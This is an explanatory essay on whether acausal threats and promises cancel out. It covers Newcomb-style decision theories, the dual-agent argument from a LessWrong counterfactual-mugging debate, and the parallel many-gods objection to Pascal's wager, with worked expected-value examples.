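# The symmetry objection to acausal threats and promises: if any act might be rewarded or punished, do the possibilities cancel?

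## What are acausal threats and promises, and why do they seem to multiply without limit?

Some decision theories, which are accounts of how an agent should choose, let an agent take account of beings it will never meet, on the ground that those beings can predict what it does and will reward or punish it accordingly. An *acausal threat* is a punishment that depends on such a prediction, with no causal contact between the two parties, and an *acausal promise* is a reward that depends on one in the same way. Critics reply that such beings are too easy to imagine. For any act, it is easy to describe one being that punishes it and another that rewards it. According to the symmetry objection, these possibilities therefore give no usable reason for or against any act.

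### How a prediction can link two agents

According to most theories of rational choice, an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Buying a $5 ticket with a one-in-ten chance of a $100 prize has an expected net gain of 0.1 × $100 − $5 = $5, so an agent who values every dollar equally buys it.

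The theories disagree about what the probability of an outcome "if I do this" means. Robert Nozick exposed the disagreement in 1969 with a puzzle he named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was that she would take only that box.

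*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is there. If p is the probability that it is, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so a CDT agent takes both whatever p is. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about outcomes. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one.

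Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, but note that it is probably the most popular form of expected utility theory. Its defenders know that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. They reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that it may be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand and still irrational to take one box once the money is in place (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

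Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third view, *functional decision theory* (FDT), which holds that one should choose as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A predictor with a 99% record presumably has a working model of the agent. The agent and the model are then like two calculators that both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. An FDT agent therefore takes one box. FDT differs from EDT where a correlation exists but nobody is predicting anything. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Under standard EDT, one should refrain, since smoking is evidence of the lesion. (Refined versions of EDT permit smoking, and then also favour taking both boxes.) An FDT agent smokes, because a lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning. An acausal threatener does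 predict its target, so both EDT and FDT agents have to take it into account.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) first sketched *updateless decision theory* (UDT), the view that an agent should follow the policy that looks best from its prior, even after observing which situation it is in. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it takes its observations into account. An example on the *Updateless Decision Theory* page of LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, shows why it matters to choose a whole policy. An agent sees how a coin has landed and asks for $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side would ask for a different sum. The agent can get stuck at $10 if it chooses its answer for each side separately, but it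 gets $20 if it chooses both answers together.

In Newcomb's problem a UDT agent takes one box. It does the same when both boxes are transparent and it can see the million sitting there, and so does an FDT agent, while CDT and EDT agents take everything in sight. From the prior, a policy of leaving the thousand has about a 99% chance of meeting a full box, and a policy of taking it about 1%. Many philosophers find this hard to swallow. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, defends taking both boxes here, on the ground that the agent is then certain to get $1,000 more than she otherwise would. (Counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for money after a coin has already come down against the agent, pushes the updateless idea further still.)

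Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that another person facing the same choice can replace the superhuman predictor in these puzzles. Suppose two people in separate rooms are each offered $1,000, and each also receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 leaves each person $1,000 richer whatever the other does, yet they get only $1,000 each if both take it and $1 million each if both decline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the two people are near-copies, each one's choice predicts the other's. A CDT agent takes the $1,000 ("defects"), while EDT, UDT and FDT agents decline it ("cooperate") if the two people are similar enough. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, adds that some variants of CDT also favour cooperation between two programs with identical source code.

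Let q be the probability that the two people choose alike. By the evidential calculation, leaving the thousand is worth 1,000,000q and taking it is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, so leaving it is worth more when q exceeds 0.5005. Lewis himself thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the two people were, and he used the figure only to show how poor a predictor could be while the puzzle survived. The threshold approaches one half as the stakes rise. With a trillion dollars in place of the million, for example, q need only exceed 0.5000000005. A large enough acausal threat or promise could therefore sway someone who reasons evidentially, even if the being making it predicts only slightly better than chance.

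### What a threat, a promise and a trade require

Newcomb's predictor in effect makes a promise, and if the million were a fine instead of a prize, she would be making a threat. But she has some contact with the agent, since she left a box in the agent's room. *“Fully” acausal trade* uses the phrase in its title only for trade between agents whose futures never interact, such as inhabitants of different universes. Such agents can still make threats and promises, but only under certain conditions.

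The being must predict the target better than chance, whether by simulating it, by proving something about its reasoning or by resembling it. It must also respond differently to different predictions. A being that torments everyone, or showers everyone with gifts, gives nobody a reason to do anything. This second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because carrying out a threat usually costs something. In an example from LessWrong, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, retaliation only adds to her losses, and a CDT agent in her place lets the matter go. A UDT agent may retaliate, if people like Bob seldom steal from agents who do. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2014 statement about Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it: a blackmailer would much prefer to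 have the victim believe in the threat and then save itself the expense. (*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints the statement.)

The target must take the response into account. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes extortion as prediction in both directions: a threatener who foresees a refusal does not threaten, and a target who foresees that the threatener will follow through is more inclined to give in. A CDT agent normally ignores an acausal threat because its act has no effect on what the distant being does. It may reconsider if it suspects that it is itself the simulation, because its act would then affect the being outside. The target must also care about whatever the being can affect, which in the fully acausal case means other people, copies of itself or states of the world that it will never see. According to LessWrong's page on acausal trade, such concern is not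 exotic, since people care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries and even of the long dead.

Suppose that the being exists with probability p, predicts correctly with probability q whether the target complies or refuses, and inflicts a loss L whenever it predicts a refusal. On an evidential calculation, the expected loss is pqL from refusing and p(1 − q)L from complying, so the threat favours compliance by p(2q − 1)L. If p is one in a million, q is 0.9 and L is ten million units, the difference is 8 units, and the target should comply if complying means giving up less than that. The difference is zero if q is one half, or if the being inflicts L whatever it predicts. The same formula applies to promises if L is a gain that the being confers when it predicts compliance.

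An *acausal trade* is an exchange in which each party does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do likewise. The simplest case is cooperation between near-copies. On LessWrong's account, the traders need not resemble each other or share any goals, and neither needs to know that the other exists, as long as each gives the other some probability of existing. The forum post *Acausal trade* compares them to people in separate rooms who can act only in their own room, but may give up some of what they want to provide what someone in another room wants. Suppose one agent values only time and lives where space is plentiful, while another values only space and lives where time is plentiful. Each can do a great deal for the other while giving up little that it values. Since a trade is in effect a pair of promises, anything that undermines acausal promises in general also undermines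 trades.

LessWrong's page acknowledges that real goals can be complex and arbitrary, and that an agent may be unable to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing. It proposes weighing a whole distribution of possible partners by their probabilities, but this distribution is very large.

### Why the possibilities multiply

An ordinary threat comes from somebody who communicates it, but the target of an acausal threat has only the thought that a certain kind of being might exist, and such beings are easy to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, imagine a decision rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a reliable predictor who rewards agents that follow this rule and punishes everyone else. A defender of CDT might say that Newcomb's problem is rigged in favour of one-boxers in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's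 predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how she decides it. This answer may well rescue Newcomb's problem, but it does little to reduce the number of possible threats and promises, because a predictor who responds only to acts can still reward any act, including the one that comes first in the alphabet.

The number of possible threats and promises grows quickly with the number of choices an agent might face. Suppose an agent might meet ten situations, each with a yes-or-no choice. A policy specifies an answer for each situation, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. For each policy, we can describe one being that rewards only that policy and another that punishes only that policy. That makes 2,048 beings, even if the size of the reward or punishment is fixed. Twenty choices give 1,048,576 policies, and thirty give more than a billion. A being could also reward any set of the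 1,024 policies and punish the rest. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide the policies like this, a number with 309 digits.

The list is also evenly divided on every choice. Of the 1,024 policies, 512 answer yes in the first situation and 512 answer no, so half of the beings that reward exactly one policy favour a yes there and half favour a no. The punishers split in the same way. The two sides can still differ in weight, because the 512 beings on one side may be even less probable than the 512 on the other.

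### Two versions of the objection

The LessWrong question *Is acausal extortion possible?*, posted by a newcomer, contains a short argument in which two different complaints are easy to confuse. In the scenario, an alien who controls a superintelligent machine simulates Earth and will have simulated copies of a person tortured if that person does not do some act X. The poster raises the complaint that X could be anything, and replies that such aliens would probably share certain intermediate goals, so their demands would not be random.

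If the poster's reply is right, it defeats what may be called the *cancellation version* of the symmetry objection, which holds that the matched possibilities have equal weight and so make no difference to which act is better. They don't cancel if the aliens' demands lean one way. But someone who accepts the reply still has no idea what X is. The reply therefore doesn't answer the *unmanageability version*, which grants that the possibilities need not balance but holds that nobody can work out which way they lean.

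The poster also replies that, on the objector's view, a person faces torture whatever she does, which is still a bad outcome. That may be true, but it doesn't answer either version of the objection, which concerns how an act changes the expected outcome. A danger that is the same for every act gives no reason to choose one over another.

The two versions of the objection need different answers. The cancellation version claims exact equality, so a critic can defeat it with one good reason to think that the punishers of some act outweigh its rewarders, or the reverse. To answer the unmanageability version, a critic needs either an estimate of the overall balance that an agent could act on or an account of how to choose without one. If the possibilities cancel, an agent can ignore them and rely on her ordinary reasons without making her choice any worse. But if they are merely unmanageable,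 her calculation still includes an unknown and possibly enormous quantity, and she needs a further argument for leaving it out.

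## How is the argument that the possibilities cancel supposed to work?

The cancellation version of the objection needs a reason to think that the punishers and rewarders of an act have equal weight, beyond the fact that both are easy to imagine. The most explicit attempt to give one came out of a dispute about counterfactual mugging. In LessWrong's version of the puzzle, Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks like giving up $100 for nothing. But before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays.

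In June 2010 several users of the forum discussed whether anyone should plan to pay Omega in real life. A critic pointed out that there might also be a No-mega, an imagined predictor that rewards people who would refuse Omega. There might be any number of other predictors, each with its own rule about whom to reward or punish. How could anybody be sure that all these possible rewards and punishments, taken together, favour paying?

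The dual-agent argument was a reply to this question. Its proposer wanted to defend paying Omega by showing that one can safely ignore all the other mind-readers. In the symmetry objection, the same reasoning is instead grounds for dismissing acausal threats and promises in general, much as the many-gods objection is grounds for dismissing Pascal's wager.

### Pairing each agent with its opposite

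Let A be any agent that predicts whether a person would pay Omega, then does X to those who would ("payers") and Y to those who would not ("refusers"). X and Y can be anything, such as a gift, torture or nothing. The *dual agent* of A, written A*, is the same as A except that it does Y to payers and X to refusers. The dual of A* is A, so each agent belongs to only one pair. According to the proposer, A and A* are equally likely in the prior, so A* cancels any effect A has on the case for paying.

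Suppose that A and A* each exist with a probability of one in a million, that X is a gift worth 1,000,000 units, and that Y is a fine of 200,000 units. The expected values, in units, are:

| | For a payer | For a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| From A* | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.8 |

To put this generally, let u(X) and u(Y) be the values of the two responses to the person. A payer can expect P(A)u(X) + P(A*)u(Y) from the pair, and a refuser can expect P(A)u(Y) + P(A*)u(X). Subtracting the second from the first leaves [P(A) − P(A*)] × [u(X) − u(Y)]. The last bracket is the stake, s, which is how much better X is than Y. Adding up all the pairs gives

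difference between paying and refusing = Σ [P(A) − P(A*)] × s

Either member of a pair can be called A, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of both brackets. The formula also works for any two acts besides paying and refusing. It assumes perfect prediction, but if both agents predict correctly with probability q whatever the person does, each term is multiplied by 2q − 1, as it was for a single threat.

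### Equal totals are enough

The proposer concluded that the total expected payoff from all these agents is 0. The argument shows only that the total is the same for payers and refusers, which is all the objection needs. In the table each total is 0.8, and it would be zero only if the gift and the fine were the same size. If X is nothing and Y is a torture worth −10,000,000, payers and refusers each lose 10 units in expectation.

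Totals can also be equal when the probabilities differ. An agent that rewards paying with 1,000,000 units balances one that punishes it with a loss of 500,000, if the punisher is twice as probable. But it would be a strange coincidence if such balances held across the whole range of possible agents, and a person who dislikes risk might still prefer paying to refusing, or the reverse. Duals avoid both problems. If at most one member of a pair exists and the two are equally probable, payers and refusers have exactly the same chance of X and the same chance of Y, so no attitude to risk gives a reason to prefer one choice over the other.

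### The premises

The argument works if every agent has a dual, the two are equally probable, their stakes are equal, and the sum over all pairs is well defined.

Every agent has a dual, since anyone who can describe an agent with two responses can describe one with the responses swapped. With more than two acts, the dual depends on which two are swapped. An agent that rewards only coffee drinkers has one dual that rewards only tea drinkers and another that rewards only water drinkers. The comparison between coffee and tea uses the dual that swaps those two and leaves the treatment of water alone. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 possible policies, and the possibilities cancel completely only if all 1,024 totals are the same, which requires 1,023 separate equalities.

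The argument depends mainly on the premise of equal probability, for which the proposer offered two grounds. The first was the universal prior, a form of *complexity prior*, which gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest full description is, halving it for each extra bit. Swapping two responses presumably changes the length of a description very little. The second was that the proposer knew of no evidence that favoured one member of a pair.

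The proposer first described the two agents as "about as likely" as each other, but treated them as equally likely when spelling out the argument. The difference matters when the stakes are large. Suppose two probabilities are both close to one in a million but differ by one part in a million. The gap between them is then 10⁻¹², which is negligible if the stake is a thousand units. If the stake is 10¹⁵ units, the same gap gives one act an advantage of 1,000 units in expected value. The proposer's grounds may support rough equality, but the argument requires exact equality.

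The definition seems to guarantee equal stakes, because A and A* have the same two responses to give. Stakes can differ if one pairs agents loosely, matching any rewarder of an act with any punisher of it. Even true duals can have unequal stakes when the value of a response depends on the act. Suppose a person can do 10 units of good by one act or 2 units by another. A doubles the good she does if it predicts the first act and otherwise does nothing, while A* doubles it if it predicts the second and otherwise does nothing. If each agent exists with probability P, she can expect an extra 10P from the first act and an extra 2P from the second, so the pair favours the first act by 8P although the two agents are equally probable. The formula above leaves this out, since it gives X the same value for payers and refusers.

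The last premise matters only if there are infinitely many pairs. Adding the agents' contributions pair by pair gives 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0, but if the stakes have no upper limit, adding the same contributions in another order may give a different total or no total.

### Honest agents with deceptive duals

The proposer wanted every mind-reader except Omega to cancel. But Omega also treats payers and refusers differently, so the proposer had to explain why it doesn't cancel with its dual, a mind-reader that swaps the two treatments. The proposer first answered that Omega has no dual, then corrected this to say that it has one, but that the dual lies.

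In this discussion Omega asks for $5 and pays $100. Omega* gives payers nothing. For refusers, it flips a coin and gives them $100 on heads. It tells both groups that it is Omega. The puzzle stipulates that Omega is trustworthy, so a being that looks and talks like Omega is much more likely to be Omega than an impostor.

Paying can be better even if Omega is only slightly more probable than Omega*. Suppose that Omega* also takes $5 from payers on tails, to keep up the pretence. On average, payers gain $47.50 from Omega and refusers gain nothing. With Omega*, payers lose an average of $2.50 and refusers gain an average of $50. If h is Omega's share of their combined probability, paying is better by 47.5h − 52.5(1 − h) dollars, which is positive when h exceeds 0.525. If h is one half, the prizes cancel and paying is worse by $2.50, the average cost of handing over $5 half the time.

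The critic replied that if honesty affects probability, many other pairs will be unbalanced too. For example, an honest being might announce that it gives $100 to people who would refuse to pay Omega, and then do so. Its lying dual would make the same announcement but give the money to people who would pay. If Omega is more probable than Omega* because Omega is honest, this honest being should also be more probable than its dual, so the pair favours refusing. Other pairs will favour paying, and there is no obvious reason why all these imbalances should cancel.

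The proposer replied that Omega's honesty is a premise of the puzzle, unlike that of No-mega and the rest. That is true, but the question was what to plan for in real life, where nobody stipulates that a being who claims to be Omega is honest. If people have ordinary grounds for trusting such a being, they may well have similar grounds for trusting others.

For the case in which all such beings are trustworthy, the proposer redefined the dual so that it reverses both an agent's behaviour and its claims about that behaviour. Both members of a pair are then honest, so honesty makes neither more probable. But the critic noticed that the two may then respond to different things. Omega truthfully says that it rewards people who would pay Omega, while its new dual truthfully says that it rewards people who would not pay the dual. A person can therefore plan to pay Omega and refuse the dual, and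 collect from both. The proposer accepted that the new dual has no bearing on whether to pay Omega, and suggested a third definition for the case in which Omega refers to itself by name, but by then the critic was unsure that there was a proof at all.

The critic had a point, because a proof must define an agent's opposite so that the two are equally probable and have opposite effects on the same choice. If we reverse only the agent's behaviour, the effects are opposite, but an honest agent can become a liar. Reversing its announcement too keeps it honest but can change which choice it responds to.

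This difficulty disappears in a fully acausal threat. The agent never communicates with its target, so it cannot lie to her, and the simple definition works. But an agent's behaviour tends to go with its aims as well as its honesty. Suppose a being in another universe wants more libraries and punishes people who refuse to build them. If its dual is otherwise the same, the dual also wants more libraries but punishes people who build them. Such a being is possible but odd. It would make sense if it disliked libraries, but then the pair balances only if disliking libraries is as common as wanting them.

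### What happens when one pair fails to balance

The proposer also admitted to some unease, because they couldn't prove that the tiny probabilities don't dominate everything once the symmetry breaks, especially when the stakes are high. The size of the stake matters only if P(A) and P(A*) differ, because when they are equal, any finite stake is multiplied by zero. Suppose a million pairs balance exactly and one does not, because the probability of A is two in a trillion and that of A* is one in a trillion. If the stake for that pair is 10¹⁵ units, two agents that almost certainly don't exist account for the whole sum, which is 1,000 units.

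This is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which an agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities accepts a seemingly worthless deal because the promised payoff is so large. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* splits the problem into a flaw in how the agent forms its beliefs and a question about how to handle improbable events with high payoffs, and proposes a linear prior to bound the losses. A similar bound would help here. For example, if no being's probability were greater than 1 divided by its stake, an unbalanced pair could contribute at most one unit of expected value. No single pair could then outweigh a person's ordinary reasons, although many small imbalances together still might. But the bound is an extra assumption about the prior, and pairing agents with their duals doesn't justify it.

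### What follows if the premises hold

If all four premises hold, the paired agents make no difference to which act is better. A CDT agent normally ignores them anyway, while EDT and UDT agents count all their responses and find that the total is the same for each act. The argument therefore can't show that EDT and UDT agents are wrong to count these responses, since it depends on counting them.

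It also applies only where the person has no reason to think one member of a pair more likely than the other. Newcomb's predictor has a dual, who puts the million in the box for people who would take both boxes, but the description of the puzzle rules that dual out. The near-copy in Lewis's prisoners' dilemma also has a dual, who reliably makes the opposite choice. A person who knows her partner thinks as she does has good evidence that she is not facing the dual.

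The argument is strongest against a purely imagined torturer that the target knows only to be possible. Even then, she can ignore it only until she learns something that makes it more likely than a counterpart that offers the opposite incentives. If the torture is bad enough, very slight evidence would suffice.

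## What does the debate about Pascal's wager show about objections of this kind?

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) argued that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should still bet that he does, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics answered that some other god might exist and reward some other bet. This *many-gods objection* is the model for the symmetry objection. But the many-gods objection is strong in large part because the reward is infinite, and the acausal threats and promises discussed so far all have finite stakes.

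### The wager

Pascal did not claim to prove that God exists. He wanted to show that belief is the best bet, and he advised people who could not believe at will to take holy water, have masses said and let belief follow. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, sets out the main version of the argument as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
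|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists. Infinity times any positive number is infinity, and adding a finite amount doesn't change that. Wagering for God therefore has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f₁(1 − p) = ∞. Wagering against God has an expected utility of f₂p + f₃(1 − p), which is finite. Wagering for God has the higher expected utility whether p is one half or one in a trillion. The argument fails only for a person who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero, because the usual convention is that ∞ × 0 = 0.

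### Rival gods

The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". J. L. Mackie added in 1982 that salvation might be available only to Anabaptists, Mormons, Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile had already gone further in *Pascal's Wager* (1966). According to Hájek's summary, he imagined a god for each real number x who likes contemplating x more than doing anything else, so there are infinitely many such gods.

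In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek points out that a rival god damages the wager only if it offers an infinite reward, which seems to rule out Kali and Odin. The rivals must also demand incompatible things. If Cargile's gods save anyone whose beliefs are adequate in other respects, a believer doesn't need to know which number her god prefers.

All these gods reward religious belief of some kind, so a defender of Pascal can say that the wager at least favours religion over unbelief. Michael Martin and Mackie blocked this reply with a god who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when they lack evidence, and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. Paul Saka, who defends the many-gods objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, calls this deity the Professor's God. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober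 suggested a possibility that needs no god, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

The Professor's God is nearly the dual of Pascal's God, because he roughly swaps the treatment of believers and unbelievers. Martin also imagined a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. This master threatens Pascal's argument less than he seems to, because a person can wager for Pascal's God, decline to wager for the master, and be rewarded by both, just as she could pay Omega and refuse its redefined dual.

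### Why infinite rewards make the objection strong

Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, builds up the objection step by step. Suppose first that there are two possible gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam then both have infinite expected utility, but unbelief does not. Adding a god who saves everybody gives unbelief an infinite expected utility too. A defender can still call unbelief the riskier bet, since a Christian is saved by the generous god and also by the one who favours Christians. The unbeliever does better to add a god who saves only sceptics:

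| | God favours Christians | God favours Muslims | God favours sceptics | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose unbelief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Each row now has infinite expected utility, provided that each god has a positive probability. Even if the first god has a probability of one in ten and the third one in a trillion, Christianity and unbelief still have the same expected utility. The objection therefore doesn't need the premise that the gods are equally probable, whereas the dual-agent argument depends on that premise. Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the many-gods objection.

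The result changes if the gods also inflict infinite punishments. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers show in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that each choice then has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞. This quantity is undefined, not zero, so it does not show that the rewards and punishments cancel. Standard decision theory gives no ranking of the choices.

### Mixed strategies

Antony Duff and Hájek found a problem that arises even if Pascal's God is the only possible one. A person can toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this *mixed strategy* is ½ × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is ∞, the same as for wagering outright. Wagering only if a lottery ticket wins is just as good. So is going out for a hamburger, if there is some chance that the person will end up believing anyway. So on Pascal's own premises, no act is better than any other.

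Bradley Monton replied that a person who gets tails is back where she started and has the same reason to toss again, so sooner or later she will wager. But in an example due to Robertson, she instead rolls a series of dice, with 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on, and wagers only if a particular face comes up. Her chance of never wagering is then (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)... = ½. Monton and Kenny Easwaran answered that she would be certain to wager if she could make uncountably many rolls, though they conceded that nobody physically could. Even if Monton is right, his reply does not solve the problem of rival gods, since someone who keeps tossing until she wagers must still decide which god to wager for.

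The problem also affects people who reject the wager. If someone gives even a tiny positive probability to all of Pascal's premises being true, then all her acts have infinite expected utility, and brushing her teeth is no better than not brushing them. This counts against the ambitious many-gods objection as well as against Pascal. If a tie between infinite values were a good reason to treat belief and unbelief as equally rational, it would be an equally good reason to be indifferent about everything else.

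### Breaking ties between infinite values

Most people would not be indifferent in a simpler case. Duncan imagines two free lottery tickets, both with salvation as the prize. One wins if a marble drawn from an urn is black, the other if it is white, and 999,999 of the million marbles are black. Both tickets have infinite expected utility, but the first is plainly better.

George Schlesinger proposed a rule that gives this answer: when several options have infinite expected utility, choose the one with the highest probability of the infinite reward. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc. It lacks the general justification philosophers have given for maximising expected utility, but any acceptable theory has to rank the first ticket higher somehow. Duncan gets the same result by giving salvation an enormous finite value, so that a 0.999999 chance of it is worth nearly a million times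 as much as a 0.000001 chance.

Jackson and Rogers think that probability alone is not enough, because an eternity of ecstasy is better than an eternity of mild contentment at the same odds. They assume that nobody can enjoy infinite pleasure at any one moment. For each worldview, they multiply a person's credence (her degree of belief) by the pleasure or pain per period and add up the results over longer and longer times. They then compare worldviews by the ratio that their totals approach.

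Their example is an imaginary agent, Peter, who is choosing among eight simplified worldviews. He gives atheism a credence of 0.5 and universalism, on which everybody goes to heaven, 0.2. Over one year or a hundred, atheism comes first. Over 100 trillion years Buddhism does, because in the example it has a long but finite afterlife. Over still longer times only the worldviews with infinite afterlives matter:

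| Peter's choice | Credence | Reward per period | Penalty per period for others | Long-run expected value per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Any of the other four | – | – | – | 0.6 |

Choosing Islam gives Peter the highest expected value, although he finds it no more probable than Mormonism or Hinduism, because the penalty for rejecting it is twice as large. The choice adds 0.03 × (10 + 20) = 0.9 to the 0.6 he can expect anyway. This gain is a probability multiplied by a stake, as in the formula for dual agents. If there were no limit on pleasure per moment, choosing a worldview could have the highest expected value however improbable the worldview was, provided the promised reward was large enough, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again.

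Any of these methods defeats the ambitious objection, because a barely possible god who favours sceptics no longer makes unbelief as good as belief. But they also make the probability of God matter, and the wager's main attraction was that it didn't. Jackson and Rogers accept that the wager may not favour Christianity, and that a person who gives enough credence to an afterlife for atheists should remain an atheist.

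### Which beliefs are stable?

Paul Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, compares infinite values using *relative utilities*, which are generalised ratios between the values of outcomes. On this approach, certain salvation can be twice as good as a 50% chance of it, although both are infinitely better than any worldly good. Bartha argues that relative utilities preserve the principle of maximising expected utility, which partly answers Sorensen's complaint.

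In later work Bartha asked what happens to a person who keeps taking the wager while some doubt remains. Since Pascal recommends acts that promote belief, her probabilities should change as she follows his advice. Bartha models this change on replicator dynamics from evolutionary game theory, in which successful types become more common each round. A god's probability rises if wagering for that god looked better than average in the previous round. Bartha counts an assignment of probabilities as choiceworthy only if it is an equilibrium, which further rounds leave unchanged.

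A simplified case shows how the process treats ties. Two jealous gods, each of whom saves only his own followers, start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the appeal of wagering on each god is proportional to his probability, and each round multiplies his probability by that appeal, then rescales the two so they sum to 1. After one round the probabilities are 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 and 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. After two they are about 0.84 and 0.16, and the first god's probability eventually approaches 1. If both start at exactly 0.5, they stay there, but this equilibrium is unstable because any difference between them, however small, grows with each round.

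Graham Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, reports Bartha's result for a larger set of possibilities that includes jealous, indifferent, nice and perverse gods, as well as no god. Bartha concludes that one should wager on the jealous god if Pascal can answer every other objection to his argument. Oppy replies that Bartha has not justified requiring a stable equilibrium, and that wagering on a cartel of jealous gods is no worse.

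Even if Bartha is right about religion, his method doesn't transfer easily to acausal threats. It lets a person adjust her probabilities according to what she would gain by believing, which makes some sense when belief is what gets rewarded and she is being advised to cultivate it. But the target of an acausal threat is deciding whether to comply. She gains nothing by persuading herself that the threatener exists, and if she shares Yudkowsky's worry about blackmailers, she may lose by it.

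### Are some gods more probable than others?

Once probabilities matter, a defender of Pascal needs a reason to think Pascal's God is more probable than the rivals. Jeff Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods that have no backing in tradition. James Franklin points out that Pascal was writing for men of the world in Paris in 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers that these men also knew of Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the paganism of Greece, Rome and the New World, and could easily have thought of others. He suspects that ruling out unfamiliar gods is little more than prejudice.

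Tradition is stronger evidence if it goes back to something that people witnessed. The evidence is then testimony, which rival religions also have. In *Thoughts on Religion*, Diderot asked why the miracles of Jesus should be true and those of Aesculapius, Apollonius of Tyana and Muhammad false. Testimony may well make Pascal's God more probable than a god who loves the number 7.3, since nobody has ever claimed to speak for such a god, but it helps much less in choosing between Christianity and Islam.

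William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest, and the idea of an absolutely perfect being is simple because it implies all the other traditional attributes of God. It is less clear that perfection implies anything about who goes to heaven. Duncan argues that a morally perfect god would not exclude people for holding innocent beliefs. He compares a god who did so to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to everyone in the class except one child with red hair. None of the children has earned the candy, but leaving one out is still wrong. If Duncan is right, the simplest god saves believers and unbelievers alike, so nobody has a reason to wager.

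A defender could also use evidence to draw up a shortlist of gods and wager only among those. Saka sees no justification for leaving out a possibility, however improbable, when so much depends on it. Jackson and Rogers reply that every decision table leaves out infinitely many possibilities, and that nobody could use decision theory otherwise. That is true, but leaving possibilities out is usually safe because they would hardly change the result. A god left off the shortlist may offer as much as any god on it, so the defender has to show that the omitted gods don't favour a different choice.

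Treating all the gods even-handedly creates a problem for Pascal too. Hájek notes that if there are infinitely many gods, a person who does this may have to give each an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any positive real number. An infinite reward multiplied by an infinitesimal probability can be finite, so betting on God is no longer guaranteed to be the best choice.

Duncan's own defence of the many-gods objection, which he calls modest, relies on a stand-off between two kinds of evidence. He gives salvation an arbitrarily large finite value H. Let p be the probability of the god who favours Christians, s that of the god who favours sceptics, and f the net worldly advantage of unbelief. Christianity is the better bet if p − s is greater than f/H. Since H is so large, f/H is practically zero, and the choice depends on which god is more probable. If p were 0.00002 and s were 0.00001,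 Christianity would be the better bet by an enormous margin.

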